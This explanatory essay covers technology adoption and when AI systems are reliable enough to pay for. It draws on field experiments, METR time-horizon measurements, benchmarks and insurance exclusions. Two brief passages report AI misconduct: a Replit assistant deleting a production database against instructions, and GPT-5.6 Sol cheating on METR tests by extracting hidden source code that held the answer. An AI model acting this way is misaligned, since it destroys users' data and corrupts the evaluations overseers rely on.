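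Nearly all of the 489 farmers in the researchers' survey could say how far apart they set their lines, but 86% could not say how large their pods were, and 87% would not guess what size was best. The researchers then ran trials on the plots of 117 randomly chosen farmers. Sixty-five of these farmers cut pods as usual, and the researchers sorted the pods into small, medium and large and grew each size on separate lines. The other 52 farmers grew pods of set weights, spaced either 15 or 20 cm apart.

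The farmers made good choices about the things they noticed. A spacing of 15 cm was best for 80% of them, and most were already using it. But they overlooked pod size. By moving from their average size to the best of the sizes they already used, they could have raised their income by an estimated 7% at the median. In the trial with a wider range of weights, the estimated gain was 38%.

Farmers saw or helped with the planting, weighing and harvesting, so they had access to all the data. Yet after the trial, their pod sizes had not changed noticeably compared with a control group's. The researchers then gave each farmer a simple table showing which size had earned the most on that farmer's own plot, and a team member explained it. Two months later, the farmers' pod sizes had increased by about 7 grams relative to the control group's, from a starting average of about 106 grams.

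The 7-gram estimate is shaky because it is statistically significant only at the 10% level, and not even at that level after controlling for fixed differences between farmers. It may also understate how strongly farmers reacted, because it averages those advised to use bigger pods than usual with those advised to use smaller ones. The difference between their behaviour before and after the table is statistically firmer, but everyone in the trial got the table, so a slow reaction to the trial itself would look the same. According to a footnote, the farmers told to use bigger pods seem to have begun doing so before they heard the advice, which is another reason to suspect a slow reaction. They may have learned from watching, or their pods may have been unusually small when the study began.

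The table gave farmers advice as well as data, and the advice could have swayed them. That probably matters less than it seems, because only about 10% of the farmers had said they would change their methods on a recommendation from the government or a charity, while about 40% said they would respond to results from other plots. A bigger limitation is that nobody measured later harvests, so the income gains are predictions.

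How can someone miss so much for so long? Hanna and colleagues explain it with a model of attention. A farmer can't keep track of everything that might affect a crop, and so looks into a feature only if, roughly,

chance that it matters × gain from getting it right > cost of paying attention

Suppose finding out whether pod size matters takes $5 worth of time and trouble, and that if it does matter, knowing the best size is worth $100 a season. A farmer who puts the chance at one in a thousand expects to gain ten cents a season, or $2 over 20 seasons, and sensibly doesn't look. But a farmer who doesn't look never sees evidence that could change that opinion, and may lose $100 a season for decades. Ignoring pod size is reasonable given what the farmer believes, but the mistake is still an information failure.

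Researchers can also use the model to find such mistakes by asking people about their own work and noting which questions they can't answer. For instance, a firm that doesn't know how long its staff spend on routine correspondence would have trouble noticing how much of that time an AI system would save.

### Employees who gain from keeping quiet

Sometimes a person inside the firm knows the truth and has a reason to hide it. Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues (2017), in *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, found this more or less by accident in Sialkot, a Pakistani city whose 135 football makers produce 30 million balls a year. A standard ball has 20 hexagons and 12 pentagons, which a cutter stamps out of sheets of artificial leather with a hand-held metal die. Unlike hexagons, pentagons don't fit together without gaps, so cutters were wasting 20% to 24% of each sheet used for pentagons.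 The researchers designed a die that packs the pentagons more tightly, so that a sheet yields about 275 instead of 250.

The new die saves a small but dependable amount. The leather and its backing make up almost half the cost of a ball, while the cutter's wage makes up less than 1%. Even if the die doubled cutting time and the firm paid for the extra hours, the median firm would lower its costs by 0.8%, in an industry with profit margins of about 8%. It would recover the cost of the die and the other changes in 43 days, whereas the American factories were typically willing to wait a year for their energy projects to pay for themselves.

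In May 2012 the researchers gave the die to 35 randomly chosen firms and demonstrated it with each firm's own cutter while the owner watched. Fifteen months later, only five of the 35 had made more than 1,000 balls with it. Of the firms that received nothing, one had also done so. It was one of the largest in the city and had ordered 32 of the dies at its own expense.

The other 30 owners had the die for free and had seen it work, but they didn't use it. Their cutters' reluctance helps explain why, though it might have looked like caution on the owners' part. More than 90% of the firms pay their cutters by the piece, and the new die is slower (in later tests, a sheet took about 27% longer). The owner would keep the saving on leather, while the cutter would earn less per hour. Of 18 owners who explained why they weren't using the die, ten gave their cutters' unwillingness as the main reason.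 The large firm that had ordered so many dies paid its cutters a monthly salary with a bonus.

In September 2013, the researchers tried again with the 31 of the original 35 firms that were still in business. They reminded all of them about the die and offered another demonstration. At 15 of the firms, they also explained the conflict of interest to the owner and offered one cutter $150 and one printer $120, about a month's earnings, to show the owner that they could use the die well. In each group, 13 firms had not yet adopted the die. Within six months, five of the 13 with the bonus offer had adopted it, and none of the 13 without it had. The sample is small, but the researchers checked all 25.9 million ways they could have divided up the firms, and none would have given a larger effect.

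During one visit, an owner told the research team that the die gave only two to four extra pentagons a sheet. His cutter privately told the team he could get ten to twelve. When the owner came in and asked, the cutter repeated the lower figure, but then cut a sheet in front of him and got 275 pieces. The firm then adopted the die.

The researchers' model suggests why owners trusted a cutter who stood to lose. In the model, a new die can be slower with no saving, slower but cheaper overall, or faster at the same cost. A cutter on piece rates will advise against both slow kinds and in favour of the fast one, so an owner who follows this advice makes a mistake only when a slow die would save money. If such dies are rare, it makes sense to listen. The city's previous new die, in 1994, was a fast one, and all 14 owners who could remember how quickly they adopted it said they did so within six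 months of hearing about it.

Owners could have changed how they paid cutters, but hardly any did. When the researchers asked why, the most common answer, from six of 18 owners, was that workers would expect extra money for the next change too.

The bonus raised adoption by 32 percentage points in the experiment, and the researchers tested whether it had worked simply as a subsidy, covering some cost they had overlooked. They estimated how large the hidden costs must have been to explain the early refusals, then simulated the effect of a $320 subsidy, the total they had paid per firm. If owners thought the die had a 50% chance of working, the subsidy would raise adoption by only about one percentage point.

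Atkin and colleagues could not separate the effect of the bonus from the effects of the talk with the owner and the cutter's demonstration, because the same firms got all three. Their adoption figures also don't show that firms kept using the die, because they count any firm that had ever made 1,000 balls with it. But three of the firms that took up the offer later bought dies of their own, which suggests that the interest lasted.

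The bonus was a single payment, and only one firm reported changing its wages because of the die, so the experiment did not resolve the conflict over pay. It made honesty worthwhile for the cutter once, and that was enough for some owners. The owners' false belief about the die was an information failure, but most had not believed the researchers who had already tried to correct it. The belief came from a different obstacle, the way the firm paid its staff. An accountant who bills by the hour is in much the same position as the cutter when a partner asks whether an AI system is any good.

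### Hospitals that misjudge themselves

People can also mistakenly overuse a technology. In *Identifying Sources of Inefficiency in Healthcare*, Chandra and Staiger (2020) found that most hospitals used a heart attack treatment too much.

Even a large difference in how often hospitals give a treatment doesn't by itself show that any of them is making a mistake or that they need a common standard, because hospitals that are better at a treatment should use it more. For example, two hospitals might each see 100 patients. At hospital A, the benefit of treatment minus its harms falls evenly from 8 points for the most suitable patient to −2 for the least suitable. At hospital B, where the staff have less experience with the treatment, it falls evenly from 4 points to −6. Treatment does more good than harm for 80 patients at hospital A and 40 at hospital B, so hospital A should treat twice as many.

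Now suppose that hospital B overrates its own skill and treats 60 patients. They still gain 1 point on average, but the last patient loses 2 points and the total benefit falls from 80 points to 60. Unlike the treatment rate or the average result, the last patient's result would reveal the error, because it should be close to zero in a hospital that judges itself correctly, whatever its level of skill.

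Chandra and Staiger used an economic model to separate two sources of variation in patient data, hospitals' differing advantage in a treatment and misallocation. They found a good deal of both. Some hospitals did have an advantage in the treatment, but most overused it, partly because they were wrong about their own advantage. By a calculation they describe as stylised, eliminating the misallocation would raise the treatment's total benefit by 44%.

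This study was observational. Doctors choose whom to treat, sometimes for reasons that do not appear in the records, so the estimated split between skill and error is only as reliable as the model. Suri's estimates for Kenyan farmers have the same weakness. "In part" also leaves room for other causes. For example, a hospital that earned more by treating patients could overuse the treatment while knowing exactly how good it was. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that better information always raises adoption, because at most of these hospitals it should have lowered it.

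### Telling the explanations apart

The three explanations predict different results when researchers change something or measure returns.

| Test | Rational caution | Information failure | Other obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving information | Adoption barely changes | Adoption changes, mostly among users whose beliefs were furthest from the truth | Beliefs may improve, but adoption barely changes |
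| Subsidising a trial | Users close to breaking even try it | Many users try it, including some with a lot to gain | Few try it, unless the money reaches whoever is in the way |
| Persistence after the trial | Most users stop when the subsidy ends | Users who find that it pays carry on | Use stops if the obstacle comes back |
| Returns of the marginal adopter, after all costs | Close to zero | Above zero if users underrate the technology, below zero if they overrate it | Above zero if something blocks use, below zero if something rewards overuse |
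| Response to the cost of errors | Less use where mistakes cost more, in line with true error rates | Use follows mistaken ideas of the error rate, and changes when users learn the true one | Use depends on who would take the blame |

No single test is enough to show whether people were cautious, misinformed or blocked. If accurate information changes nothing, that is evidence against information failure, but the users could still be cautious or blocked. High returns at the margin are evidence against caution, but don't distinguish blocked users from misinformed ones. The two tests are much stronger in combination. In Sialkot, a demonstration had little effect although the returns were high, which suggested to the researchers that there was an obstacle inside the firms. Nobody knows what the rejected energy projects would really have returned, so we have only half of this evidence for them.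 The Kenyan farmers who switched in and out of hybrid seed gained about nothing from it, as caution would predict.

Each test can mislead. Information has no effect on people who don't believe it, as in Sialkot, so an information experiment may fail because users distrusted the messenger rather than because they already knew the facts. The same problem can affect experiments that give firms facts about AI. A subsidy can lead a cautious firm to try a technology, and if it does better than anyone could have expected, the firm will keep it, even though its earlier refusal was reasonable. A small positive return at the margin doesn't prove that refusing was a mistake, since some owners dislike risk.

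None of these studies tested whether people rely on a technology less when its mistakes would be more serious. A researcher could test this by comparing tasks that the technology performs equally well but where mistakes differ in seriousness. A careful user of translation software would rely on it more for internal emails than for contracts. Someone who refuses to use it for either may overestimate how often it makes mistakes, or may work for a manager who has banned it.

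We can't tell from an adoption rate alone which of the three cases applies, and the answer may differ between firms in the same population. Sialkot probably had firms of all three kinds. A tenth of the firms made so few balls that they would have needed more than eight months to recover their costs, and some of those may have been right not to adopt the die. Other owners were wrong about what the die could do. At one firm, the owner agreed to take part in the bonus scheme but left the decision to his cutter, who refused because he expected no share of the savings and thought $150 was not worth the trouble that would follow.

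Suppose 40 of 100 firms adopt a technology. The other 60 might all lose money on it, in which case 40% is the right rate. Or only 30 of them might lose money, while 15 are misinformed, 5 have an internal obstacle and 10 have both problems. A survey would show 40% adoption in both cases. In the second case, accurate information alone would raise adoption to 55%, removing the obstacles alone would raise it to 45%, and doing both would raise it to 70%. The ten firms with both problems would adopt only if both were fixed, so a researcher who tried one remedy at a time could easily mistake them for firms that were right to decline.

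## How reliable must an AI system be before using it pays?

An AI system that makes mistakes can still be worth using if the mistakes are cheap or easy to catch. The *reliability threshold* is the success rate above which using a system on a given task pays. It depends on five quantities:

- *s*, what the system saves on each task, after paying for the system itself
- *v*, what it costs to check the result
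- *r*, the share of tasks that the system gets right
- *d*, the share of its errors that the check catches
- *L*, the loss from an error that nobody catches

The system gets a task wrong with probability 1 − *r*, and the check misses a share 1 − *d* of those errors. Multiplying the two gives the chance that a bad result slips through, and multiplying that by *L* gives the average loss per task. Using the system pays if

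*s* − *v* > (1 − *r*)(1 − *d*)*L*

or, solved for the success rate,

*r* > 1 − (*s* − *v*) / ((1 − *d*)*L*)

Suppose a wholesaler saves $20 on each supplier invoice by having an AI system enter it, but overpays by $500 whenever an error goes uncaught. If nobody checks the entries, the system has to be right more than 96% of the time to save money, because four errors in 100 invoices would cost $2,000, the full amount saved. Suppose a customs broker also saves $20 on each declaration, but an uncaught error costs $50,000 in fines and delays. The broker's system has to be right more than 99.96% of the time, because four errors in 10,000 declarations would cancel the savings.

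| Loss per uncaught error | Threshold with no check | Threshold with a $5 check that catches 80% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 96% | 85% |
| $50,000 | 99.96% | 99.85% |

The check lets both firms tolerate 3.75 times as many errors. The wholesaler can then accept 15 in 100, a fairly relaxed standard, but the broker can still accept only 15 in 10,000.

Checking lowers the threshold only if it costs less than *d* × *s*, which here is $16. The accounting practice that spent as long checking each AI-prepared return as preparing one had a *v* as large as its *s*, so even a perfect system would have saved the practice no money unless it stopped checking.

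### What the formula leaves out

Somebody still has to repair the errors that the check catches. If each repair costs *m*, the condition becomes

*s* − *v* > (1 − *r*)[(1 − *d*)*L* + *dm*]

If an employee redoes the invoice, *m* is the $20 the firm had hoped to save, and the wholesaler's threshold rises from 85% to 87%. If the employee has to trace the mistake through the accounts at a cost of $100, the threshold rises to 92%. The broker's threshold barely moves because a repair costs little compared with $50,000.

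The formula also compares the AI system with a person who never makes mistakes. If the broker's staff get one declaration in 1,000 wrong, their errors cost the firm $50 per declaration on average, and the accuracy an unchecked AI system needs falls from 99.96% to 99.86%. A manager who ignores staff errors will turn down systems that would have saved the firm money.

Another difficulty is that *L* is an average, which a few very expensive errors can dominate. Suppose that 99 out of 100 uncaught errors cost $10 each and the other one costs $49,000. The average is about $500. But a firm that has made 50 such errors has a 61% chance of never having seen the expensive kind, in which case it would probably estimate *L* at $10.

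The size of the disaster depends on what the system can access as well as on the task. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an AI assistant from the coding company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. Such a loss has little to do with the value of the requested job. A firm can lower *L* by giving the system fewer permissions, though the firm may then save less.

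### Long tasks

An *AI agent* is a system that carries out a task by itself in many steps, such as opening files, running programs and sending messages. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and one bad step spoils the result, an agent completes a 50-step task about 61% of the time (0.99^50). To reach the wholesaler's 96% over 50 steps, each step would have to succeed 99.92% of the time.

Checks along the way make an agent much more reliable. If a check catches 80% of failed steps and the agent gets one more try at each of those, its chance of completing all 50 steps correctly rises to about 90%. If the check catches every failure, as a complete set of automatic tests for a program would, the chance rises to 99.5%. This is one reason to expect agents to become worth using sooner in software than in work where mistakes show up months later.

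But a retry helps only if the failure was partly bad luck. An agent that misunderstands a company's returns policy will misunderstand it again. The calculation above treats every attempt as independent, so it gives the most favourable case.

### What a 50% success rate is worth

The best-known measurements of agents come from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. METR rates a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's *50% time horizon* is the length of task that METR expects it to complete successfully half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

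A 50% success rate is far too low for the customs broker, but it can be enough for a long job, because a long job saves more. Suppose using an agent for a programming job saves $2,000. Reviewing the result costs $300 and catches 95% of failures. When the review catches a failure, a programmer does the job by hand and the $2,000 saving is lost. At *r* = 50%, using the agent pays as long as an uncaught failure costs less than $30,000. The quality of the review matters about as much here as the quality of the agent. If the review catches only half of the failures, the $30,000 limit falls to $4,800.

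Most office tasks are shorter and need a higher success rate. METR also publishes 80% horizons, which are far shorter. In February 2026, it put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's newest model, at 14 and a half hours and the 80% horizon at 63 minutes. (After METR corrected a mistake in its method, the first figure was about 12 hours.) If long tasks were chains of steps that each had the same risk of failure, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon. In the original figures it was about a fourteenth, so the model evidently fails some short tasks for reasons other than length.

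METR gets these figures by fitting a logistic curve to each model's results. Extending the February curve to a 96% success rate gives a horizon of about two minutes. Extending it to 99.96% gives a fiftieth of a second, a meaningless figure because the curve is unreliable that far out. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains why there is no official 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a handful of faulty tasks could distort the result. METR expects a similar trend at higher success rates, but a buyer also needs to know how long the horizon is at those rates.

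Even the 50% figures are rough. METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 of them were eight hours or longer. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra also reports that, of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. That gap matters a good deal to a firm that would run each job once. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, re-ran METR's analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But a consistent error in those human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

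Firms that hope to raise reliability by splitting a job into smaller pieces may gain little on jobs of up to half an hour, at least on METR's tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking a person two minutes were nearly as hard for AI models as tasks taking 30 minutes, and that difficulty rose steadily with length outside that range. If a three-minute piece is about as likely to fail as the whole half-hour job, a chain of ten such pieces is more likely to fail than the job done whole.

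### Success rates on real work

METR's tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, and mostly involve software. METR says the tasks resemble what a new hire or freelancer with no background knowledge could do, and that agents did worse on messier tasks. The agents' scores also dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic test.

Even at OpenAI, which knows its own tools well, coding agents' success rates vary widely by task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how its staff use these agents. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), the agents completed 79% of checks on training runs and 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, but only 25% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of finished models. METR also found weaker results where success is hard to check.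 According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that AI models do far worse on real work than on benchmarks. Naam compares the length of task that the same models can complete 80% of the time, and finds that the horizon projected from METR's data is 33 times longer than the one OpenAI measured on its internal work and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam's September figures imply that the 80% horizon on real work was about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

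Those ratios are probably too high. The projected horizons come from scores on ECI, an index that combines many benchmarks, and the projection for September, 26.7 hours, is about as long as the 50% horizon that METR measured in November. Employees may also ask for things that nobody could do. If more than a fifth of requests were impossible at every length, no system would have an 80% horizon. But even if Naam is wrong by a factor of five, a firm that expected a 27-hour horizon on its own work would be badly disappointed.

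The Remote Labor Index avoids some of these problems because it uses freelance projects that somebody paid for. Evaluators count how often the AI's result is at least as good as the human professional's. When Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025 (*Remote Labor Index*), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its new model, Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*).

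Whether 41.3% is good enough depends mostly on whether the client can recognise a failure. Suppose a client would otherwise pay a freelancer $600 for a product video and can see at a glance whether the AI's version is good enough. Trying the AI first costs $100, including the client's time. If it fails, the client hires the freelancer. Because the client notices every failure, *L* drops out and the threshold is *v*/*s*, or about 17%.

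| Success rate | Average result of trying the AI first |
|---|---|
| 2.5% (best agent, October 2025) | −$85 |
| 21% (Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra, November 2026) | +$26 |
| 41.3% (Fable 5.2, November 2026) | +$148 |

This client was right to ignore AI in the autumn of 2025 but would be wrong to do so a year later. A client who can't judge the result, for example a translation into a language nobody at the firm reads, would need a far higher success rate in both years for AI to be worth using.

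### Consistency

An agent that always succeeds on half of its tasks and always fails on the rest has the same average success rate as one that succeeds half the time on every task. The first is much more useful, because once a firm learns which tasks it can do, the firm can use it only for those.

Rabanser and colleagues measure how consistent an agent's results are by running each task several times and calculating (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. The score is 1 for a task with the same outcome every time and 0 for a task that succeeds in half the runs. They combine this score with measures of whether the agent takes similar steps and uses similar resources each time. They also measure whether it copes with faults and rewordings (such as "end my plan" for "cancel my subscription"), and whether its stated confidence matches its results. Across 15 models and two benchmarks,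 they found that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, while accuracy rose much more. The study predates the models of autumn 2026, which may do better.

Real agents fall between the two extremes. METR found that GPT-5, released in August 2025, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of roughly two hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports on an agent that uses the same model to operate ordinary desktop programs. The agent completed about 78% of tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% in all ten. For the 42% it completed in some attempts but not all, a buyer would learn very little from a successful demonstration about how often the agent would succeed in daily use.

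Accurate confidence estimates from the agent would be worth money to a buyer, because staff could check only the low-confidence results. That would lower *v* without lowering *d* by much.

### Why a firm can't look up its own numbers

In November 2026, the best AI scores were 41.3% on a benchmark of freelance projects and 12% on GDPx, which Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) built from difficult work in fields such as chip design, law and finance. A wholesaler cannot learn from either figure how often AI would process its invoices correctly. The fastest progress may also not carry over to other work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answer.

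A firm can measure *r* by testing the system on its own work, but high thresholds require far more test cases. To be 95% confident that a system is right more than 96% of the time, the wholesaler needs about 75 test invoices without an error. For the same confidence at a threshold of 99.96%, the broker needs about 7,500 declarations without an error. At 200 declarations a year, that would take more than 37 years, and the maker would have replaced the model many times by then. The broker could sensibly refuse AI without ever finding out whether it was good enough.

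The share of errors caught, *d*, depends on who does the checking, how tired they are and how convincing the errors look. A firm could estimate *d* by planting mistakes and counting how many its reviewers find, as long as the planted mistakes resemble real ones. Automatic tests can mislead too. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the model cheated so often that its time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted those runs. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. A firm relying on a similar test would count such a run as a success.

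A firm that has never had a serious AI error has to guess *L*, the cost of such an error. That cost depends on the firm's contracts and customers, which no benchmark covers.

### Does use fall as errors become more costly?

If firms behaved as the formula implies, they would use AI less where (1 − *d*)*L* is high, other things being equal. The surveys described earlier loosely fit this pattern. The most common uses, in marketing and writing, produce drafts in which mistakes usually do little harm and are easy to spot. Most users also keep a person on the task, who can catch errors.

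The spending data fit less well. Finance firms and engineering teams are among the heaviest spenders on AI, although their mistakes can be very expensive. Software has good automatic tests, which raise *d*, and AI models are unusually good at it, which raises *r*. It also pays high wages, which raise *s*. Because sectors differ in all of these at once, comparing them can't isolate the effect of *L*. The surveys record what people use AI for, but not what a mistake would cost them.

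In an Anthropic survey of more than 80,000 people, which Rabanser and colleagues cite, unreliability was the most common concern about AI. But the survey doesn't show that this concern reduces use, because people who worry about mistakes may still use AI every day and check the results.

Safety engineers have long set stricter reliability standards where failures would be more serious. The strictest level in one international standard requires a probability of dangerous failure below one in 10,000, and American aviation regulators aim for at most one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the formula, an unchecked AI system that saves $20 a task would need to meet the one-in-10,000 standard if each error cost $200,000, and a few hundred test runs would be too few to establish that it did.

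### What insurers think an error costs

Insurers have a financial reason to estimate *L* well, and since the beginning of 2026 many have been trying to avoid paying it. General liability insurance covers a business against claims that it injured people or damaged their property. In January, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard wording for much of the industry, introduced exclusions for generative AI. According to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, one exclusion removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury.

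The exclusions are optional, and the law firm Jones Day (2026) notes that other policies, such as cyber insurance, may still pay for some AI losses. But insurers appear keen to use the exclusions. Insurance Journal (2026) quotes a lawyer in the field who has seen more and more insurers ask state regulators for permission to use them. Fenwick, another law firm, explains that ordinary policies previously often covered AI risks without mentioning them, which left the extent of the cover unclear.

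An exclusion has no price, so it doesn't show how large an insurer expects the losses to be, but its wording suggests that insurers don't know. ISO's definition of generative AI includes any system trained on data that can create content or responses, so it would apply to a tool for drafting newsletters as well as one that gives medical advice. With a long record of claims, insurers could charge more for the dangerous uses and keep covering the harmless ones, as they do with drivers. In *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks*, the lawyer Darryl Smith describes the exclusions as a step towards helping insurers define and price the risk, which implies that pricing is still at an early stage.

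Insurers may have reasons other than ignorance for excluding AI. A fault in one widely used model could produce claims from thousands of businesses at once, and an insurer might refuse that risk even if it knew the average loss exactly. It might also hope to sell AI cover separately. So the exclusions are weak evidence that AI errors are expensive, and better evidence that outsiders can't yet tell which uses of AI lead to large losses.

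Insurance exclusions can still make caution more sensible, because they change who bears the loss. Suppose a policy covers all but the first $5,000 of a $50,000 error. For the insured firm, *L* is $5,000, and an unchecked system that saves $20 a task has to be right 99.6% of the time. If an exclusion removes that cover, *L* rises to the full $50,000 and the threshold rises to 99.96%. The firm can then tolerate only a tenth as many errors from the same AI system.

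Some firms may not have noticed the change. "Personal and advertising injury" includes claims such as libel and copyright infringement in an advertisement. A firm that started using AI in marketing because mistakes there seemed cheap may be uninsured for claims it thinks are covered.

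## How much do returns to AI vary, and do users judge them correctly?

The same AI system can help one business and harm another. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports a five-month experiment with 640 small-business owners in Kenya, in which a randomly chosen group got an AI adviser that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The published version reports no detectable average effect on revenue or profit. But the adviser made owners whose businesses had been doing badly at the start do nearly 10% worse, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15%. If the two groups were equally large, the average would be a gain of about 2.5%, which is not close to the estimate for either group.

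Strong and weak business owners asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they differed in which advice they followed. According to *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026), a review of the research, the stronger owners were more likely to act on suggestions specific to their business, and the weaker ones on generic recommendations. If an owner asks about slow sales, a chatbot might suggest both a discount and a weekly delivery to the office block across the road. The discount is easier to try, but it loses money if price wasn't what kept customers away. An owner's return therefore depended on the owner's judgement, and those who most needed advice were the worst at choosing which suggestions to follow.

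Skill with AI may also differ from general ability. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, had people teach themselves a technical subject, some with ordinary materials and some with a language model. The people who improved were those who could get useful answers from the model, filter them and check them. Neither grades nor prior knowledge predicted who improved. Results varied less when participants had conceptual maps.

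At the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, the weakest workers gained most from an AI assistant. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a four-week experiment from early 2024 with 5,940 customer service agents, all with less than a year in the job. About half got an assistant that suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a reply, which the agent could send, edit or ignore. Access to it raised customers' ratings by an average of 0.04 points on a five-point scale. But ratings rose by 0.81 points for agents who started in the lowest-rated fifth and fell by 0.28 points for those in the highest-rated fifth. Customers of the top agents also came back with the same problem slightly more often.

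The assistant seems to have disrupted the way the top agents worked. Alibaba's agents handle two to three chats at once, and when the top agents used the assistant, they spent longer away from each customer, often because they were starting on another customer's problem.

The 0.81 estimate looks too high. Among bottom-fifth agents with the assistant, the average rating rose by 0.80, from 2.18 to 2.98, so the estimate implies that the AI caused all of the rise. But some agents land in the bottom fifth because of a month of bad luck and would recover without help. Subtracting the recovery of similar agents who had no assistant should have left an effect noticeably smaller than 0.80. Luck could also exaggerate the fall among top agents. Ni and colleagues report that their results hold when they sort agents by speed instead of ratings, which makes the pattern more credible but doesn't confirm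 its size.

Weak performers gained at Alibaba and lost in Kenya, probably because Alibaba's agents work within fixed rules about what they may offer a customer, so a poor choice of reply could do little damage. A Kenyan business owner could act on anything the chatbot suggested.

Returns vary a great deal between tasks within one company, too. Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, report seven randomised experiments at a large international online retailer in 2023 and 2024. A chatbot that answered shoppers' questions before they bought raised sales by up to 16.3%, but the retailer had previously offered no live help at that stage. AI improvements to search and product descriptions raised sales by 2% to 3%, and some of the AI-written advertising had no detectable effect. Managers had picked the uses they thought most promising, so a random list of tasks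 would probably have done worse. (Two of the researchers had been consultants to the retailer, and a third worked there.)

### Large firms gain more

Each of these experiments covers one company or one kind of user. A study from the Bank for International Settlements and the European Investment Bank, *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026), used data on more than 12,000 firms in the European Union and the United States. It found that AI raised labour productivity at European firms by 4% on average, but the effect depended heavily on firm size. The confidence intervals below are based on the study's standard errors.

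| Employees | Estimated effect on turnover per employee | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 9 | −6% | −19% to +7% |
| 10 to 49 | −4% | −13% to +5% |
| 50 to 249 | +4% | −1% to +9% |
| 250 or more | +8% | +3% to +13% |

Only the largest firms clearly gained. A firm with 20 employees that hears about the 4% average and doesn't adopt AI may be judging its own case correctly, although the interval for firms of its size includes a worthwhile gain. These returns are gross, because turnover per employee doesn't subtract the cost of the AI.

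The 4% estimate is less certain than it looks. Firms that adopt AI tend to be larger and better run already, so Aldasoro and colleagues could not simply compare users with non-users. Instead, they matched each European firm with five American firms of the same size class and sector that had similar investment, financing, innovation and management practices. If most of the five used AI, they counted the European firm as an adopter. They reasoned that the American firms' decisions don't depend on what else is happening at the European firm.

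But within a sector and size class, two European firms get different American matches only because they differ in investment, financing, innovation or management. A firm that tracks its performance closely is more likely to count as an adopter, and close tracking may well raise productivity without any AI, as similar practices did in the Indian textile plants. Some of the 4% could therefore come from good management. The estimate is also sensitive to the statistical controls, rising to about 16% without adjustment for firms' assets, profits, debt and investment.

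The study's definition of AI includes big data analytics, and its data run from 2019 to 2024, so much of what it measures is older than chatbots. The result on training may be the most useful one for a firm with low returns. The gain from AI was 5.9 percentage points higher for each additional 1% of total assets that a firm invested in training, and 2.4 points higher for each additional 1% invested in software and data. If those differences are causal, a low return partly reflects how a firm uses AI, and the firm could raise it.

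Even among similar firms, a few can account for most of the gain. In *Mapping AI into Production*, an experiment with 515 fast-growing startups, learning how other firms used AI raised revenue most at the 90th percentile and above.

### Believing that AI saves time

If returns differ this much, a user has to work out what AI does in their own case. In early 2025, METR tested whether people can do this (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). It recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and a simulated coin flip decided for each one whether they could use AI.

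Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut the time a task took by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks actually took 19% longer with AI. A developer could therefore believe that a job that takes an hour without AI took 48 minutes with it, when it really took 71. Outside experts' predictions were even less accurate. Economists predicted that tasks would take 39% less time with AI, and machine learning researchers predicted 38% less.

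That slowdown is out of date. The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic has since replaced several times. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, and it published the results in February (METR 2026). The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more).

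METR considers these figures unreliable because developers had become unwilling to give up AI. More of them refused to take part, though METR's cut in pay from $150 an hour to $50 probably contributed. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI halves the time for three of them and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 15%, but if the developer withholds those three tasks, the trial will show no saving.

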